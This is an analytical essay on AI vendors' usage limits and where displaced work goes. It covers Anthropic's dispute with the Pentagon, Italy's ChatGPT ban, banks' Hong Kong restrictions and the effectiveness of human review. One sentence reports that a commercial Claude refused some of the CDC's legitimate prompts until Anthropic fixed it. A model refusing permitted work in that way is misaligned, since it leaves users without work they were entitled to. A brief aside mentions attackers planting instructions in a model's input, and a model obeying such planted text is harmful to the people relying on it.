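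Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. On weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for a task where a mistake could kill people. Amodei wrote that the proposals came from knowledge of how the models fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the military ran its operations. On surveillance, Anthropic was also worried about the law, which it believed was never written to address some kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. A promise to use Claude only lawfully doesn't resolve the concern that the law allows too much.

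The Pentagon's fear of a veto was stronger in principle than on technical grounds. Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it for the military's systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. But a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, and refusals can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic arranged a fix.

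Both sides also cited the unpredictability of language models. Anthropic treated it as a reason to keep Claude away from autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges suggested that it could justify the Pentagon's distrust of Claude, and one called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind, so the same reason for distrust would apply to the models that replaced it.

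### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had stretched the definition of a supply chain risk. The ruling also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It didn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, since Lin accepted that the department could choose its vendors. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

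The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic after the company refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

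Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the effect of the Washington decision in the same way. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it for their other business.

Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.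 United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take up the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The consequences of Anthropic's refusal may deter other vendors from writing even narrow limits into their terms. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million contract was worth. Over a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner had already switched from Claude to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

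### Where the classified work went

OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. On 1 May the Pentagon announced similar agreements "for lawful operational use" with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first version listed seven companies and that Oracle joined later that day.

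The best account of the move comes from Michael, who told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a targeting and intelligence system built by the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong reason to say that the change had gone well, and the Pentagon hasn't published figures to check these claims against.

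Both replacements Michael named are closed models, which is the main reason to think most of the work went to closed rivals. Open-weight models may have taken some of it. Michael told CNBC in May that the Pentagon had signed both open-source and proprietary suppliers so that it would no longer depend on a single company. DW describes Reflection as an open-source AI start-up. Nvidia has released open models too, but it also sells chips and development tools, and SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the contracts covered. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also publish some open-weight models alongside their closed ones.

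The difference between open and closed models matters less here than it would for a bank, because Anthropic couldn't monitor the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon was already using Claude much like an in-house system, except that Anthropic's terms still applied. Switching to an open-weight model would have removed those terms but very little monitoring.

Claude remained in use during the transition. In March, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. This did not necessarily violate any order, because Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the transition. In April, news reports cited in the San Francisco ruling described the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

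One official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and used it at home, where they could do in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether any of this was government work. If it was, the Pentagon's choice of vendor led to the same kind of covert use that employee surveys find in companies.

### The limits in the new contracts

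OpenAI says it kept limits very similar to Anthropic's. A company spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, control of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's public policy also requires the company's approval for national security uses.

The Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound like those it had just refused from Anthropic. The Intercept concludes that OpenAI's agreement ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. If that is right, the agreement's ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to the law, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even where the law did not prohibit the use. After criticism of the first version, OpenAI renegotiated some of the wording on surveillance and weapons.

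Outsiders can't settle the point because the government redacted all the text in the most relevant part of the contract, the "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but that is weak evidence that those companies have fewer safeguards, since the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

Another document in the release described models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and that OpenAI rejected it. On either account, somebody at the Pentagon wanted a model that would seldom refuse requests. That differs from wanting looser terms, because terms restrict what users may do but don't stop the model from answering.

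OpenAI may be closer to the military's work than Anthropic was in one respect, because the February amendment lets it place engineers with military commands to help staff use its system. The engineers might notice a forbidden use that Anthropic could never have seen, though their job is to make the system useful, not to police it.

Even less is known about the other companies. The Pentagon said the companies had agreed to "any lawful use", according to *The New York Times*, as quoted by Currier (2026), in *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work*. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails.

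### Narrow limits can move a lot of work

Anthropic refused two military uses but never banned the whole sector. It allowed intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and, apparently, help with choosing targets. The Pentagon took nearly all of this permitted work elsewhere too. So a developer that replaces a broad ban with a narrow one may still lose customers, at least those that object to having limits at all.

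The case also exposes a gap in the break-even formula, which counts only forbidden uses. Nobody outside the government knows what share of the two forbidden uses moved to another vendor. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used a language model for either of them, and it may not have had immediate plans to. What certainly moved was permitted work. Suppose that *n* permitted uses move for every forbidden one, and that each does *x* more harm with the new vendor than with the old. The limit then lowers total harm only if

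*d* × *H* + *n* × *x* < *h*

In an invented example, if 50 permitted uses move for each forbidden one, and each becomes more harmful by 2% of *h*, the limit loses its whole benefit even if the forbidden use stops completely. If the new vendor's models are as good and as well governed for ordinary work, *x* is zero and the move does no harm. If they are better, as Michael says of ChatGPT, *x* is negative and the move reduces harm. The sign of *x* is hard to guess because most of the governance of military work comes from the military. Commanders, military lawyers and the laws of war govern an analyst's work whichever model the analyst uses. So does a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, though the Pentagon can rewrite it.

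For the two forbidden uses, the move removed a check that didn't depend on the Pentagon, but the check was weak. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or a journalist, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. The limit on weapons also covered less than it seems to, because autonomous weapons don't need a chatbot. *The New York Times* reported in August on fully autonomous drones that ran machine learning software on Nvidia chips.

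Few other customers could do what the Pentagon did, because it had several suppliers under contract and could threaten a vendor's other business. A regional bank that dislikes one clause in Anthropic's terms has no such power, and would more likely work around the clause than replace every system that uses Claude. Hegseth's remark about having many other vendors is probably the part of the episode that applies most widely. If all four companies with 2025 contracts had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, turn to weaker suppliers or build its own model.

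### Google and Project Maven

Maven had already changed vendors once because of a vendor's ethical objections. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google supplied software that identified objects in the video. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter. In June 2018 the company said it wouldn't renew the contract when it ended the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

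The work carried on without Google. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken it over, and Amazon and Microsoft also won related work. Palantir's version of Maven grew into one of the US military's main systems for finding targets. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for it worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's departure clearly didn't prevent that growth, but it can't be the reason for it either. The growth followed advances in AI and the war in Ukraine, where armies saw what such systems could do.

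Google's refusal didn't last either. In 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2026 it joined the agreements for classified networks.

Google chose to leave, whereas Anthropic wanted to stay and offered to help with the transition if the Pentagon preferred another vendor. In both cases the work went to established American companies that were more willing to do it, not to obscure or unsupervised tools. Neither vendor's refusal visibly reduced what the military did with AI. Google's withdrawal may have had a less visible effect, such as a delay while Palantir caught up, but no one seems to have measured it.

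### Rules that require vendors to allow all lawful uses

In a memo of 9 January 2026, during the talks with Anthropic, Hegseth made the Pentagon's position a general purchasing rule by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's San Francisco lawsuit challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation, but not this memo, so Judge Lin's ruling leaves it in place. The wording of the May agreements is consistent with the memo.

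Civilian agencies may get a similar rule. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a clause that would require AI vendors to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. The clause was still a draft that spring, and it is unclear whether the agency has since adopted it.

Rules like these change how displacement works. Normally a customer who finds a particular term inconvenient looks for a vendor without it. Under the Pentagon's rule, officials have to reject any term that is stricter than the law, even if nobody at the department wants to do what the term forbids. A vendor can then keep the customer by dropping its limits or rewording them to forbid only what is already illegal.

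## What do users do when access to a closed model is cut off?

The Pentagon gave up Claude in a dispute over what the military could do with it. Other users have lost access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to their own work. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, two American banks cut off their Hong Kong staff's access to Claude in 2026, and in June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline.

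None of these losses of access came from a sector-wide ban, so they can't show how many high-stakes users such a ban would displace. They give some idea of where people turn when they lose a tool at short notice. The best-documented responses were trying to reach the same tool by another route and using a rival closed model. The main evidence of a move to open-weight models is a fall in three American companies' share of one marketplace, and most of that fall probably had other causes.

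### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it believed OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The ban let economists compare developers in Italy, who lost ChatGPT over a weekend, with those in nearby countries, who kept it.

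Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used public GitHub records to compare developers in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. The sample included about 8,200 developers. The main outcome was whether a developer published a release, meaning a finished version of a program, on a given day. Among developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, relative to the change in Austria and France. There was no clear difference over the next three working days. Developers who listed no organisation showed no clear change at any point.

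Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation was that Italians lost time looking for ways around the block and then found them. But only about 2.4% of these developers published a release on a typical day, so the 50% drop amounts to roughly 23 missing releases in the whole Italian sample. The paper's broader measures of output didn't change significantly.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached different conclusions. They followed over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries and covered four working days before and after the ban. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced developers, defined as those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. Project owners also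 accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers closed fewer issues (logged bugs or tasks), but that result was only weakly significant.

The improvement may have occurred because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023 and beginners were slow to notice. However, *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The two studies found opposite effects, so the ban is poor evidence of how much stopping AI use reduces productivity. The 50% figure from 2023 is no longer safe to cite.

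The finding on workarounds held up better, since it appears in both versions of the paper. Italians' Google searches for tools that bypass internet blocks jumped on the first working day of the ban and faded over the next three. The number of people using a hard-to-block form of an anonymity network rose by about 9% over the week. *Beyond Code* reports that searches for bypass tools returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted the ban. These figures don't show what share of ChatGPT's users evaded the ban, because they cover all Italian internet users and a search doesn't prove that anyone got through.

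In the break-even formula, workarounds count as covert use (*k*), not as movement to a substitute (*d*). Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub Copilot (a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology), Claude and Google's Bard were accessible in Italy during the ban, but they didn't measure whether developers switched to any of them. Few good open-weight models existed in April 2023, and the four-week ban gave people little time to rebuild their work around one.

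Covert use could be easier under usage terms than it was in Italy. A loan officer whose vendor forbids automated credit decisions doesn't have to get round a technical block, because the chatbot still works. But a loan officer who knows the rule might hesitate, whereas Italian developers had no reason to think that using ChatGPT was wrong in itself. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid bypass tools on their networks, so the Italian workarounds probably happened mostly on private devices. Employers can see as little of what happens on those devices as they can of the personal accounts that employees admit to using in surveys.

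### Why two banks took Claude away from Hong Kong staff

In April 2026 Goldman Sachs removed Claude from the internal AI platform used by its Hong Kong bankers. The bank had consulted Anthropic, interpreted its contract strictly and concluded that employees in Hong Kong shouldn't use any Anthropic product, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had never officially "supported" Claude in Hong Kong.

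JPMorgan followed in June, dropping Claude from a list of approved models because of the wording of Anthropic's usage terms in the bank's licensing agreement (Nair, 2026, *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports*). A source quoted in FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* said the problem was Anthropic's explicit ban on using its models in Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Semafor reports that Anthropic keeps its products out of mainland China because it fears that Chinese AI companies could train their own models on Claude's output.

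The contract explains JPMorgan's decision better than pressure from the US government, which Semafor also describes. The government had restricted Anthropic's newest models only days earlier, but its order covered two models and all foreign nationals, wherever they were, whereas JPMorgan withdrew every Claude model, and only in Hong Kong. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that colleagues elsewhere kept access. Goldman had also acted about two months before the order.

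Goldman's bankers still had Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on the same platform, a source told Reuters. News reports on JPMorgan don't name a replacement, but Claude had been one of the models in a drop-down menu, so the obvious substitute was another model on that menu. OpenAI doesn't make its models available in Hong Kong either, according to Fortune (2026), yet Goldman's decision didn't extend to its OpenAI contract. OpenAI may have agreed to different terms with the bank, or Goldman may have read similar terms less strictly.

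This is the closest case so far of a regulated, high-stakes organisation obeying a vendor's terms. It supports Klyman's expectation that companies will comply because their lawyers dislike risk. It also suggests that displacement can be nearly complete and still do little harm. If Goldman's bankers moved every task from Claude to ChatGPT, *d* was 100%. But both are closed models that the bank had already approved, and its own controls applied to both, so *H* was probably close to *h*.

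That outcome depended on another closed vendor being available for the same work. Anthropic's rule excluded users by region, and its competitors' models could still do the same tasks. If all of a court's vendors banned bail recommendations, the court would have no closed model to switch to, so an open-weight one would become much more attractive. A bank also can't satisfy a regional ban by adding a human reviewer, as it could if the terms allowed the use on condition of human review.

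The banks also complied late. Claude had never been supported in Hong Kong, but bankers there used it until Goldman examined its contract in detail. Even with its many lawyers, Goldman may have been breaking its vendor's terms, or at least reading them generously, for some unknown period. Compliance also had a downside for Hong Kong. *Hong Kong must wake up to the cold hard geopolitics of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that the city's standing as a financial centre suffers if its teams lose tools that teams in Singapore or New York keep.

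In early August 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX barred its Hong Kong staff from using Claude, but only after its corporate account had been suspended, according to 信報財經新聞's *加密貨幣交易所OKX禁駐港員工使用Claude*, which cites Bloomberg. OKX acknowledged that some of these employees' access might not have fully complied with Anthropic's regional policy. It said it would send their requests to "other suitable models", which it did not name. OKX has since regained its account.

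Anthropic also disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that about 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers that broke its rules, according to *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese article on Claude account bans. On revenue of about $33 billion, that would be $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure includes breaches of commercial terms as well as the usage policy, and it counts only customers that Anthropic caught. 袁 thinks Chinese users generated a considerable part of it. Nothing indicates how many of these customers were banks or public bodies, but the sum is too large to treat Goldman's behaviour as typical.

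Anthropic tightened these rules again in a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. Eligibility now depends on ownership as well as location, so an overseas company controlled from an unsupported region can't use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Such a company can't regain access by moving its staff to another country, so it has more reason than Goldman to switch to an open-weight model, particularly if other American vendors exclude it too.

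### The June 2026 withdrawals

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its Mythos and Fable models and to suspend access for all foreign nationals. He cited concerns that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could gain access to them, Nair reports. Screening every user was so complicated that Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for everyone, according to *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI accepted a similar restriction on GPT-5.6, then its latest model, which it would supply only to customers the government had cleared.

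Customers lost access to the best models but could still use the vendor's older ones. JPMorgan's staff outside Hong Kong could still use Claude on 18 June, several days after the order, so the simplest response was to go back to an older Claude model, which required no new contract and probably no new security review. The shutdown was also temporary, as Chan notes, which reduced the incentive to make a larger change.

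There is little direct evidence of what organisations did. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to disable or reroute any software that could call the suspended models, and to record when access stopped and which substitute they used, if any. Companies that followed this advice have the best evidence on switching, though they have no obvious reason to publish it.

Some who reacted publicly considered other closed models. Fortune reported that Japan had suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cybersecurity. According to the same article, Chinese models still lagged behind American ones, with DeepSeek's V4 roughly level with models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March. A government that wanted the strongest possible cyber defence would have noticed a gap of a few months, but a lender summarising loan files might not have.

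Others saw an opening for open-weight models. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting off non-Americans drew the world's attention to China's alternatives. One of these, Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2, came out around the same time and nearly matched the leading American models on several benchmarks. The founder of a music start-up told AFP that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. That shows interest in switching, but not from a high-stakes user whose mistakes could put people's liberty or water supply at risk.

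### What OpenRouter's figures can show

The AFP story cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models through one service. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% of usage in January to 33% in June, and DeepSeek took a clear lead. In a story about the withdrawals, this looks like evidence that losing access drove users to Chinese open-weight models.

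That cannot explain most of the fall, because the order came on 12 June, more than five months into the period. If the June figure is an average for the whole month and the share had stayed at 55% until the order, the share would have had to drop overnight to about 18%, and stay there, to bring the average down to 33%.

Such a collapse is very unlikely given what Anthropic withdrew. Fable 5 was still new in June, and FStech mentions that Microsoft had blocked its employees from using it on 10 June over data retention concerns. The three companies' 55% share in January therefore came from other models, and taking Fable 5 offline didn't remove those. For the order to explain the fall, customers would have had to abandon models that still worked, including Google's, which the order didn't cover.

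The three companies' share could have fallen without any customer leaving. If their traffic had doubled while everyone else's grew fivefold, their share would have dropped from 55% to 33%. Price probably mattered too, since Hürriyet Daily News reports that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. Cheap models also attract bulk work that customers would not have paid a premium vendor to do, which raises usage without taking work from other models.

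The remaining 67% includes any closed models from other companies, so it doesn't measure open-weight use either. A request to DeepSeek through OpenRouter runs on a provider's servers, not the customer's.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. The service is designed for people who want to change models easily, so it mostly suits software developers and small companies building AI products. In a 2025 study of its traffic by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, role-play made up about half of the usage of open-weight models. A large bank would more often sign a contract with a model developer or a cloud company, and its requests would then not appear in OpenRouter's figures. Switching on OpenRouter also takes unusually little effort, since it can mean changing one line of code, so its customers' behaviour is best read as an upper limit on how fast a bank or a police force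 would switch.

Daily figures for each model would be a much better test than two monthly totals. If traffic moved from Fable 5 to older Claude models on 13 June, the order caused almost no displacement. If it moved to GLM-5.2 and returned when Fable 5 did, the displacement was brief. Traffic that stayed with GLM-5.2 after that would be the most worrying result for vendors, because it would mean they can lose customers for good after a short interruption.

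## Do conditional permissions work better than bans?

A lender that can keep using a vendor's model by adding a reviewer has little reason to look for another tool. That is the main advantage of a conditional permission over a ban, but it protects applicants only if the condition prevents some of the harm. The evidence on human reviewers is mostly discouraging. Limits built into equipment or software look more dependable, but they suit only some uses.

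Even weak review can work better than a ban that many users evade. In the earlier loan example, the vendor's model wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 applicants, while the substitute would wrongly refuse 50. If the vendor requires review, and the reviewers catch a quarter of the wrongful refusals without adding mistakes of their own, 15 remain. A ban would also leave 15 if 30% of the decisions moved to the substitute and the rest involved no wrongful refusals, so review is better if more than 30% would move. If lenders that gave up AI would wrongly refuse 1% of their applicants, that threshold falls to 12.5%. But if the reviewers catch nothing, requiring review is no better than allowing unrestricted use.

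### Review by a qualified person

A reviewer may have information the model lacks. For example, a loan officer might see that the model has treated a seasonal worker's winter payslip as a normal month's pay. The officer also has to leave correct recommendations alone, because overriding the model at random adds errors.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 policy documents with research on how people use algorithms. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an official can avoid the restriction by approving every output unread. Others rely on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight but do not define it. Anthropic's terms also require a reviewer to "meaningfully review" a recommendation. They specify who is qualified to do it, but not what a meaningful review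 involves.

Green concludes that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. They tend to accept bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London, for instance, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Training doesn't fix the problem, and explaining an algorithm's output can even increase people's trust in wrong answers.

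Later experiments have mostly had similar results. Gaudeul and colleagues ran one for the European Commission in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that didn't.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Requiring a qualified reviewer therefore seems worthwhile, but even the most experienced reviewers missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

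Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave written cases to 457 hospital clinicians, who were right 73% of the time without AI. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Explaining the biased model's reasoning didn't significantly help. Errors from language models also seem to lower doctors' accuracy. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had training in using AI. Those whose language model gave some deliberately wrong answers scored 73%, while those whose model gave no deliberately wrong answers scored 85%.

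These experiments may exaggerate the problem, since no real patient or applicant would suffer from a careless answer. They may also understate it, because a loan officer with 80 files to clear by five o'clock has less time than a volunteer, and a model that is right 98% of the time gives the officer little reason to stay alert.

The evidence from courts is more mixed. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's risk score for some defendants and not for others. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail. They also found that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, so the judge was a real safeguard against a weak tool.

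Elsewhere, judges have done harm by overruling algorithms. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. By contrast, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, possibly because they had other information about the families.

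Green's second objection is that requiring review can make a bad tool look acceptable. An agency that would never let software set sentences may buy it if a judge has the final word. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the judge or clerk, who didn't choose the software and can't fix it. By the same reasoning, a conditional permission in the loan example would attract lenders who would otherwise avoid AI, so more applicants would face the model's mistakes.

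OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem in its national security principles. It warns that reviewers may trust the system's output too readily, have too little time to check it, or not understand the system well enough to step in. OpenAI therefore commits to considering whether a person can exercise real judgment, as well as whether one is nominally involved. This commitment covers national security and law enforcement customers, but not a lender under the ordinary terms.

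An organisation could test its reviewers by including a few recommendations it knows to be wrong in their work and counting how many they catch. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms require this. The test would cost little, and a vendor or regulator could ask to see the results instead of relying on a promise about the reviewers.

### Telling the person affected

Disclosing that AI was involved gives a refused applicant a reason to ask questions, complain or apply elsewhere, but it doesn't correct the decision. It helps only if the applicant notices it and has somewhere to complain. Anthropic's terms require customers to make this disclosure, but not to explain the decision or offer an appeal. American law already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, so loan applicants mainly learn from the notice what else to ask about. An applicant for a flat may have no right to reasons and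 can do much less with the information.

New York City's Local Law 144 is probably the best test of a disclosure rule for algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

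This doesn't mean 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, because researchers who count the employers that comply still can't tell how many violate the law.

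Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and American regulators treat a result below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination. Nearly all the published results were above 0.8, perhaps because employers withheld worse ones. The law sets no minimum score, but an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it, because the report could help someone sue. Fines for breaking the law run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

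The city waits for complaints before enforcing the law, and the researchers knew of none. Job candidates are unlikely to file any. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the same project, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. By early November 2024, Gerchick (2025) had found only 44 public audit reports, covering 116 audits.

Active checking finds more potential breaches. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same group. The agency has since promised to be more proactive. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) presents the Comptroller's findings as a warning to clients, so compliance may improve.

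Anthropic's terms have a similar weak point. They exempt internal summaries that are not the final recommendation, so a lender can decide that its model merely summarises, tell applicants nothing and believe it has complied. A vendor's rule also carries no fines. But adding a sentence to a refusal letter costs much less than an audit and reveals little that would help a plaintiff, so lenders may be more willing to do it than New York's employers were to publish their results.

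### Limits that the model can't override

For machinery, Anthropic requires safety limits that work independently of the model. For example, a simple controller at a water plant can block any chlorine dose above a set level, even if the model sends a command for ten times that amount. The limit still works when the operator is tired or an attacker has planted instructions in the model's input.

The controller can't stop a dose that is within the limits but wrong for the day's water. After heavy rain a plant may need more chlorine than usual, and a model that fails to raise the dose leaves the water less safe without breaking any limit. The controller can also fail together with the model if both read the same faulty sensor. The required "safe state" also depends on the equipment. A robot arm is usually safe when it stops, but a plant that stops adding chlorine may send out undisinfected water.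 The person watching the equipment has to deal with such cases, and Green cites long-standing research that automation makes the remaining human work harder and erodes the skills it needs.

Software can have similar limits. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from giving users direct access to a model. The company therefore lets some customers use Mythos 5 through products that return only a finished result, such as a suggested repair for a flaw in their code. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack on that flaw, because the product has no way to pass on the request.

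A legal publisher could build courts a comparable tool that returns precedents on bail but doesn't let users upload a defendant's file. Clerks couldn't easily use that tool to get bail recommendations, whereas they can ignore a clause in a contract. The approach only works for tasks narrow enough to specify in advance.

### Reviewing only the decisions that hurt

Anthropic lets customers skip human review for four kinds of decision that are "wholly favorable" to the person: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial payments, approvals with conditions, and all refusals still need review.

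The exemption keeps human review for refusals, because a claimant who is wrongly refused may go without treatment, while one who is wrongly paid is better off. It also gives reviewers more time for each refusal. If an insurer handles 1,000 claims a week and the model recommends refusing 200, staff who could spend three minutes on every claim can instead spend 15 minutes on each refusal. Hurried reviewers often accept wrong advice, so this may protect claimants better even though the model decides most cases alone.

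It also gives the insurer a small incentive to pay, since payment saves the cost of a reviewer. But other policyholders bear the cost of mistaken payments, and a government that overpays a benefit may later demand the money back from someone who has already spent it. The exemption can also hide discrimination. If the model quickly approves most claims from one neighbourhood and sends most claims from another to a slow human queue, the second group waits longer even if reviewers eventually approve every claim.

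Loans don't qualify for the exemption, which makes sense because approval doesn't reliably favour the borrower. A loan they can't repay harms them. Releasing a defendant before trial favours the defendant but can endanger other people. Anthropic's ban on suggesting criminal justice decisions covers release as well as detention, which is consistent with that concern.

### Approving customers before they start

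A vendor that approves customers in advance can refuse a customer before that customer has built anything it would want to move elsewhere. Microsoft did not have that chance with Unit 8200, which moved its recordings before losing access.

OpenAI once required approval for every application that developers built on its models. In 2021 it published guidelines on which uses it would almost always approve and which it disallowed. It dropped the approval requirement in October 2022, about a month before it released ChatGPT, and it probably could not have reviewed each application at the scale that followed.

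OpenAI has since gone back to requiring approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It now also requires approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, which seems to describe marketplaces such as OpenRouter. Without that rule, a customer OpenAI had refused might reach the same model through an intermediary that screened customers less strictly.

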